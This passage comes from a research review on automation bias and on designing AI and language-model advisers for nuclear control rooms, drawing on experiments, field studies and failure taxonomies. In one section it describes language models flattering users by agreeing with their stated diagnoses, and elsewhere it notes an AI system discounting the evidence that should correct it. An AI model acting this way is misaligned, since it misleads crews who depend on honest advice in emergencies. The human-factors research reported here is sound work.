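Cognitive forcing techniques can make people think before they accept advice. A display can hide the advice until the user has recorded an answer, delay it, or show it only on request. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study gave the lowest ratings to the techniques that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Plant managers who choose a display based on operators' preferences might therefore choose a less safe one.

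The benefit is less certain when the advice is text. Ashktorab and colleagues tested three techniques, one of which required people to write their own answer before they saw the language model's. Across 272 tasks, the techniques improved the quality of the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from the model's invented facts. People in the group that normally wrote first used more of the model's text when they did not have to write first. The researchers suggest that these people were making up for their earlier effort. A crew that must diagnose first only in certain events might similarly rely more on the adviser in other events.

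Deciding first also has a drawback when the adviser is right. In the invented example, the one unaided crew in five that misdiagnoses the tube rupture would see the right answer only after committing to a wrong one. This is a concern because most of the crews in the Halden recordings formed an explanation early and kept it. A supervisor who has announced a coolant leak to his colleagues may find it hard to withdraw that diagnosis a minute later because the computer gives a different one.

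### Supporting the user's own assessment

Another approach gives people the information they need to make their own judgement. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested this approach in two phases, each with 90 people recruited online. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe. They studied six charts of the proposed landing path, made a decision, saw whether the AI agreed, and then made a final decision. Each participant did this ten times, with no time limit.

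A third of the participants saw only the charts. Another third first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and judged whether conditions were safe. The rest also answered questions about that information, such as which satellite was closest. Half of each group also had to mark every chart as good, bad or doubtful. The AI's landing decisions were always right in the first phase and right 60 per cent of the time in the second. Participants did not know that the AI failed only in certain weather.

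With the perfect AI, participants who had the background information made better first decisions. Before seeing the AI's answer, they agreed with it 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for those without the information. After seeing it, agreement was about 90 per cent in every group. The information brought no visible gain in final decisions because people without it adopted the AI's correct answer.

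Background information helped when the AI was wrong. Participants who had more of it were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with wrong advice (p = 0.0006), but the best-informed participants still did so about 40 per cent of the time. Some of them may have made the same mistake before they saw the AI's answer, so this figure is not a commission rate.

The background information raised participants' effort and mental demand. Marking the charts also tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating, and did not significantly improve anyone's decisions. The researchers say that their technique calibrated trust, but the background information changed participants' reliance on the AI and had no significant effect on their trust ratings in the second phase (p = 0.48). *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the journal version of the same study, adds that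 participants could tell in which situations the AI was unreliable.

The technique may work less well in a control room than the study suggests, for two reasons. First, participants who lacked the background information could not have looked it up, so some of their agreement with wrong advice came from ignorance rather than automation bias. A reactor crew already has the containment and radiation readings, so a display could only prompt them to check those readings sooner. Second, the AI gave participants its judgement of the background conditions before they assessed the landing path, and that judgement was always right. A reactor adviser that misread the condenser monitor would not give the crew this help.

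All the participants decided before they saw the AI's recommendation, so the experiment cannot show what effect deciding first had. But it suggests that deciding first is not enough if people decide without the relevant evidence.

### Language models as advisers

Explanations from a language model can make its errors harder to catch. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which explanations from ChatGPT lowered people's accuracy when its answer was wrong. It also cites one by Kim and colleagues in which people who had AI help with medical questions checked facts less and did worse. A fluent paragraph about a coolant leak could correctly mention the falling pressure, the falling level and the procedure number, and still lead the crew to misdiagnose the accident.

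References to evidence partly reduce overreliance on a language model's answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on a language model, while sources helped people reject more of its wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In a control room, each sentence of advice could link to the live reading behind it, so that if the model wrongly claimed containment pressure was rising, the operator could see that the reading was flat.

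Language models also tend to agree with opinions that their users express, which AI researchers call sycophancy. If a supervisor asks "This is a coolant leak, isn't it?", the model may agree even when he is wrong. A second opinion then appears to confirm his mistake, and the crew is worse off than with no adviser. For the same reason, deciding before consulting the model protects the crew only if the model is not given their decision. A safer design would send the model the plant data without the crew's diagnosis, or have it list the evidence against whatever diagnosis the crew proposes.

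How confident a language model's answer sounds may have little to do with how accurate it is. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which 301 Americans judged the reliability of answers to questions ranging from school to professional level. The researchers found that these judgments did not match the answers' actual reliability. Mark Steyvers, one of the researchers, points out that language models' answers do not automatically include a level of confidence, so a wrong answer can sound confident.

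Displaying a confidence figure may not be enough to change how much people trust a language model. Kellij (2025) gave chatbot users no reliability information, a figure of about 75 per cent certainty, or a colour code in which dark blue stood for about 75 per cent and light blue for 25. Neither the figure nor the colours significantly changed their trust. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations from a language model that made plans also had no significant effect on trust, which depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. That link between trust and correctness is less reassuring for reactor crews, who often learn whether a diagnosis was correct only after they have acted.

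*Trustworthiness and Trust*, an Idaho National Laboratory review by Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), covers trust in such tools for nuclear plants. It found 41 relevant papers: 21 on the trustworthiness of the system, nine on its performance, six on perceived risk and five on the operator's skill. When the stakes were high, people relied on automation more in some studies and less in others. Nobody had yet studied how the risks of running a reactor affect trust in a language model.

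The review is a good guide to what might raise or lower trust, but a weaker guide to whether trust rises and falls with accuracy. One of its formulas makes trust depend partly on a sum of six qualities of the model, including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. In a simple sum, good privacy could make up for poor truthfulness, which it cannot do for a crew deciding whether a steam generator tube has broken.

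Yamani and colleagues were also running experiments on colour-coded confidence, measuring participants' behaviour, trust and eye movements. They were extending the work to compare university students with the laboratory's employees, who may know more about reactors than the students but are not a control-room crew.

No published experiment appears to have tested licensed operators with a language-model adviser. The nearest studies test the software alone:

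- Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, had an AI agent deal with an abnormal boron concentration and write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. They concluded that it could carry out commands and adapt operating settings.
- AIwire (2024) reports that Argonne's diagnostic tool with language-model explanations correctly identified faulty sensors at a test facility for liquid-metal reactor components. The researchers concluded that it could give operators trustworthy explanations, although the reported test was of the diagnosis.

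New guidance from Idaho, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026), sorts evaluations of nuclear language models by stage of development and by whether software or people carry them out. The evaluations before deployment include tests of whether the system works for users doing real tasks. The guidance names kinds of evaluation but leaves the choice of method for later guidance, so a developer could carry out these tests without ever showing users a wrong answer. Its example of work on user trust is MIRACLE, a small language model that searches the NRC's public documents. There is more time to correct a mistake in that setting than in a control room.

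### Choosing a display for the tube rupture

Nobody has measured the drawbacks of these displays with reactor crews facing a wrong diagnosis, so the table lists the drawbacks that the experiments and the running case suggest.

| What the crew gets | How it might expose the false coolant leak | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the diagnosis | The crew sees that a key reading counts against it | Little time, but more trust in wrong advice if the reasons are one-sided |
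| Readings that separate the two leading diagnoses | Containment pressure is flat and condenser radiation is high | Some reading time; designers must prepare the comparisons |
| A confidence figure | A low figure prompts a check | Very little time, but more rejection of good advice |
| A warning from a second model | The explanation does not fit a normal coolant leak | False warnings, and less checking when there is no warning |
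| The AI's label only after the crew's own diagnosis | The crew names the rupture before it sees the label | A delay, more effort, and a risk of clinging to a wrong first diagnosis |
| A language model's answer with links to readings | A linked reading contradicts the text | Time to read and to follow the links |

The case is strongest for showing the readings that distinguish between possible diagnoses, because the crew can then check the AI's advice quickly without having to trust another of its judgements. Ohio State University reports a similar principle from the developers of joint activity testing, that a machine should show people how its assessment differs from the actual situation, even when it cannot detect the difference itself. A list of readings that engineers had chosen in advance for "coolant leak or tube rupture" would do that, since the AI's diagnosis would not determine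 what the crew saw.

This takes a lot of preparation. With 200 possible events there are 19,900 pairs, so engineers would have to limit the work to events that resemble each other. An adviser may still confuse two events that nobody expected to look alike. The display also needs readings from more than one instrument, in case the condenser monitor is the one that has failed. Some operators will see the contradiction and discount it, as people did in the AutoCAMS experiments. Practice with false diagnoses may help these operators more than another panel would.

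The delay from first looking up the readings that distinguish the possible diagnoses matters less during a slow leak than just after a rupture, when a steam generator is filling. A plant could avoid most of the delay by hiding the AI's label from only the shift technical advisor, who would diagnose the event from the instruments while the supervisor began work with the label in view. The two would compare their answers before the crew took any step that was hard to reverse. This would give the crew a second opinion that the AI had not influenced, but when the advisor was wrong and the AI right, the crew would also have to settle the disagreement during the emergency.

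## Field observation and reports of automation failures

Reactor crews do not yet work with AI advisers, so the field evidence concerns older automation. Researchers have interviewed Swedish turbine operators, watched British rail signallers at work and collected accident reports, mostly from aviation.

### Turbine operators who slow the automation down

Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, studied the automatic system that starts and stops the turbine at a Swedish nuclear plant. He watched operators through mirrored glass during training on a full-scope simulator and interviewed seven turbine operators. The system takes the turbine from standstill to full power in programmed sequences and checks plant conditions along the way, but it gives no diagnosis and uses no AI.

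Operators can work in three modes. In manual mode they start pumps and move valves themselves, following written procedures. In step mode the system completes one sequence and waits for the operator to start the next. In automatic mode the system runs the sequences without stopping unless it encounters a problem.

The operators preferred step mode. They told Andersson that the sequences ran too fast to follow in automatic mode. Step mode gave them time to read the procedure beforehand, so they knew what should happen, and to check the result on the wall panels afterwards. Manual mode let them follow the plant more closely, but they thought it made mistakes more likely and could give them tunnel vision.

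These operators chose step mode, giving up some speed so that they could verify what the automation had done. This is encouraging, but they seldom used the system and may have been cautious because it was unfamiliar. People who consult an adviser every day might check it less.

One operator described causing a turbine trip by starting a sequence that had an unfulfilled condition. He didn't know about the condition because the panel showed unfulfilled conditions only when someone pressed a button. Similar events had happened in simulator training. Andersson attributes the mistake to operators using the turbine system too rarely to remember that, unlike elsewhere in the control room, they could not leave an alarm unaccepted without consequences. The case still resembles an omission error, since the operator relied on a panel that showed nothing wrong.

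The plant's organisation contributed to this lack of practice. Simulator training took place once a year and prioritised emergencies. The turbine ideally went through a full shutdown and start-up only once a year, and this involved two of the seven shift teams. If teams were assigned at random, a given team would have about a 36% chance, or (5/7)³, of missing the event three years in a row. Andersson adds that the company needs enough in-house expertise to set usability requirements for the supplier. A diagnostic adviser would raise the same problems, because operators would seldom see it handle a real disturbance.

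Making automation easier to use does not necessarily prepare operators for unexpected events. Andersson describes a comparison of two dialysis machines. Nurses found the newer, more automated machine easier to operate, but it left them less prepared for unexpected events than the older one, which had forced them to learn its functions by heart. The researchers did not test the nurses' knowledge directly.

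### Signallers who understand their software

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, compared operators' trust in automation with their behaviour on ordinary shifts. They observed 21 British rail signallers who had at least five years' experience with software that sets routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers can leave the software alone, pre-empt it by setting a route themselves, or switch it off. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signaller then rated 19 statements about the software.

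On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of their time monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on matters unrelated to signalling. Time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent. Signallers at the same workstation differed widely, although they had almost the same traffic.

Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the software than those who intervened most, and a better understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated its competence. Laboratory studies had mostly found that competence and reliability mattered more than understanding. The signallers' long experience may account for the difference. They agreed that the software performed well in normal running, and rated it poorly during disruption. If everyone knows roughly how good a system is, competence ratings will not explain why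 some people intervene more than others.

These results are suggestive but weak, because the main comparison was between eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of activity required 57 tests, and nine appeared significant, when about three would by chance. One signaller also behaved very differently on two days, although the same workstation was running smoothly on both, so 90 minutes of observation is a poor measure of a person's habits.

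Signallers with more quiet time were more confident that the software was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. This confidence could lead to commission errors, but Balfe and colleagues did not record whether the software's decisions were right. They also treated interventions as disuse, although a signaller who overrides a poor decision is relying on the software appropriately. The study therefore links trust to reliance but does not show whether either was well calibrated.

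### What counts as a failure

In most experiments on automation, the researchers decide when and how the automation fails. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, argues that researchers have defined such failures either too narrowly or too broadly. Under a narrow definition, designers can claim that automation did not fail as long as it did what they had built it to do. The broadest definition counts any unexpected behaviour as a failure, so readers cannot tell what an experiment has tested.

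Their classification groups failures by mechanism, the characteristic way in which components, software and people work badly, alone or together. The right-hand column of the table applies this classification to an AI adviser.

| Category | What goes wrong | Possible case with an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | A fault in hardware or programming removes or degrades a function | The advice panel goes blank |
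| Systemic automation failure | Automation acts on bad inputs, works outside its design conditions or hides a failing component | A condenser radiation monitor reads low, and the adviser names a coolant leak |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design keeps operators from knowing what the automation is doing | The adviser starts ignoring some sensors without showing it |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | Poor training, workload or usability leads people to misuse the automation | Training has not covered the events that the adviser cannot recognise |

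The nuclear example comes from Roth's commentary on the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, where similar reactors fared differently after the same disaster. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, she attributes the difference partly to race conditions, in which the result depends on which event happens first, and corner conditions, in which several extreme circumstances coincide. In Unit 1, the logic that closed a cooling system's valves if a pipe broke also sent the closing signal when it lost electrical power. How far the valves closed depended on the order in which the power supplies failed. The logic worked as designed but cut off cooling that the reactor needed, and site managers believed for hours that the cooling system was running.

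Experiments seldom include failures of this kind. In a review of 164 studies of automated driving, Kanaan and Donmez could classify 93 failures. Most involved unexpected or hidden modes of operation, and only two studies used a systemic failure. The review partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson's impression that researchers rely almost entirely on sudden, unexplained loss of the automation, but it supports their complaint that the failures used in experiments lack variety.

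### Objections from other researchers

The article drew 15 commentaries in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Mica Endsley, who developed the freeze method of measuring situation awareness, pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each category of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accept this and are looking for such evidence in their current Halden experiments on systemic failures. In a laboratory experiment by Wickens and Clegg, people did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with no diagnosis, which suggests that some distinctions matter but does not show whether the cause of a wrong diagnosis does.

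Endsley also objected that the classification did not separate causes from effects and blamed operators for slips. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a classification need not model causes, and that most entries under slips named poor usability, training, workload or company policy. They still reworded some entries, partly because Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, had warned that others could use the categories to assign blame. The Swedish turbine trip shows how hard it is to separate slips from interaction breakdowns. The operator did not press the button, which is a slip, but the panel showed the condition only once the button was pressed, which is an interaction breakdown.

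Endsley also repeated the criticism of the researchers' earlier simulator experiment and added that the order of the scenarios might have affected the results. The researchers replied that they had randomised the order, but conceded that stricter balancing would have been good practice.

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on displays that show what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson consider this too limited because they think researchers should first learn which failures recur. Mumaw's approach suits the turbine trip, which a better panel might have prevented. It would help less with a false coolant-leak label, because an accurate display would show a false label just as faithfully as a correct one.

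Other commentators wanted a wider view of automation failure. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* places failures within a system of several people and several machines. Skraaning and Jamieson sympathise, but they fear that a definition covering every bad outcome would leave experimenters with nothing specific to test. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) propose a complementary classification and observe that operators regard any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as an automation failure. The operators' definition is the most useful one for a reactor crew, because a wrong diagnosis is just as misleading when the software has worked as designed.

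### Injected errors and errors that arise in the plant

When researchers swap the correct label for a false one, every crew sees the same error, and all the instruments that contradict it still work. This design suits a study of how much influence wrong advice has on people. With a real error, operators may have less evidence against the advice, or the advice may be only partly wrong.

When the AI adviser's error comes from a faulty radiation monitor, a fair comparison requires giving the unaided crews the same faulty monitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25 per cent of unaided crews wrongly diagnose a coolant leak, compared with 50 per cent of crews whose adviser has made the same mistake. The adviser then accounts for 25 percentage points, and the faulty monitor for some of the rest.

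Several systems can also combine to hide a fault. In Air Transat flight 236, an aviation case that Mumaw collected, an active automatic system concealed a component failure. Something similar can happen when a steam generator tube leaks while the reactor is running. As reactor water leaks into the steam generator, the automatic level control reduces the feedwater, so the water level stays steady. The leak then shows up as a mismatch between the feedwater going in and the steam coming out. A crew that checks only the level would find no evidence that the adviser was wrong.

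An AI adviser can give incomplete advice in situations its designers did not foresee. In the Halden scenario with two damaged steam generators, an adviser trained on single faults might correctly identify the larger leak but omit the smaller one. A crew that accepted this advice would be partly right, so researchers would also have to score whether the crew kept looking for other faults. An AI system may also discount the evidence that should correct it. Cummings describes a vision system that discounted sensor data because the data did not match expectations.

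Loft, another commentator, says that most laboratory studies, including his own, present a fixed number of automation failures at random times. Participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. In aviation and defence, he has seen people learn which circumstances make automation unreliable. Calibrated trust depends on this knowledge, so a simulator study should link some of the adviser's errors to a condition that crews can recognise, such as a suspect monitor, and give them a chance to learn the link.

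Errors that arise from faulty inputs are harder to control, because the same model might give correct advice despite a false reading in one run and not in another, depending on what the crew does. Researchers could record the model's output in a trial run with the faulty monitor and replay it to every crew, at least until a crew's actions change the plant enough to make the recording unrealistic.

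### What interviews and event reports miss

Event reports are a good source of scenarios for simulator studies because they can describe combinations of faults that an experimenter would not have invented. But they cannot be used to calculate a rate of automation bias, because they do not record how many times advisers gave wrong advice. Twelve reports of crews following wrong advice would mean a rate of 80 per cent if advisers gave wrong advice 15 times, but 3 per cent if they gave it 400 times. Crews also have little reason to report an error that they caught at once or that did no harm.

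Researchers can learn from interviews why operators made a choice. Balfe and colleagues could measure how often signallers intervened by observing them, but not why, whereas Andersson's operators could explain why they preferred step mode. However, operators cannot describe an omission error they never noticed, and they may remember checking more carefully than they did. Some will also keep quiet if they expect punishment, and Andersson notes that incident reporting depends on a culture without scapegoating.

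Hindsight distorts both kinds of evidence. An investigator who knows that a steam generator tube broke can immediately pick out the condenser radiation reading. The crew saw it among many other alarms and may have had good reason to suspect that the monitor was faulty. Before calling the crew biased, the investigator should establish what each display showed at the time and ask operators who do not know the outcome to diagnose the event from the same readings.
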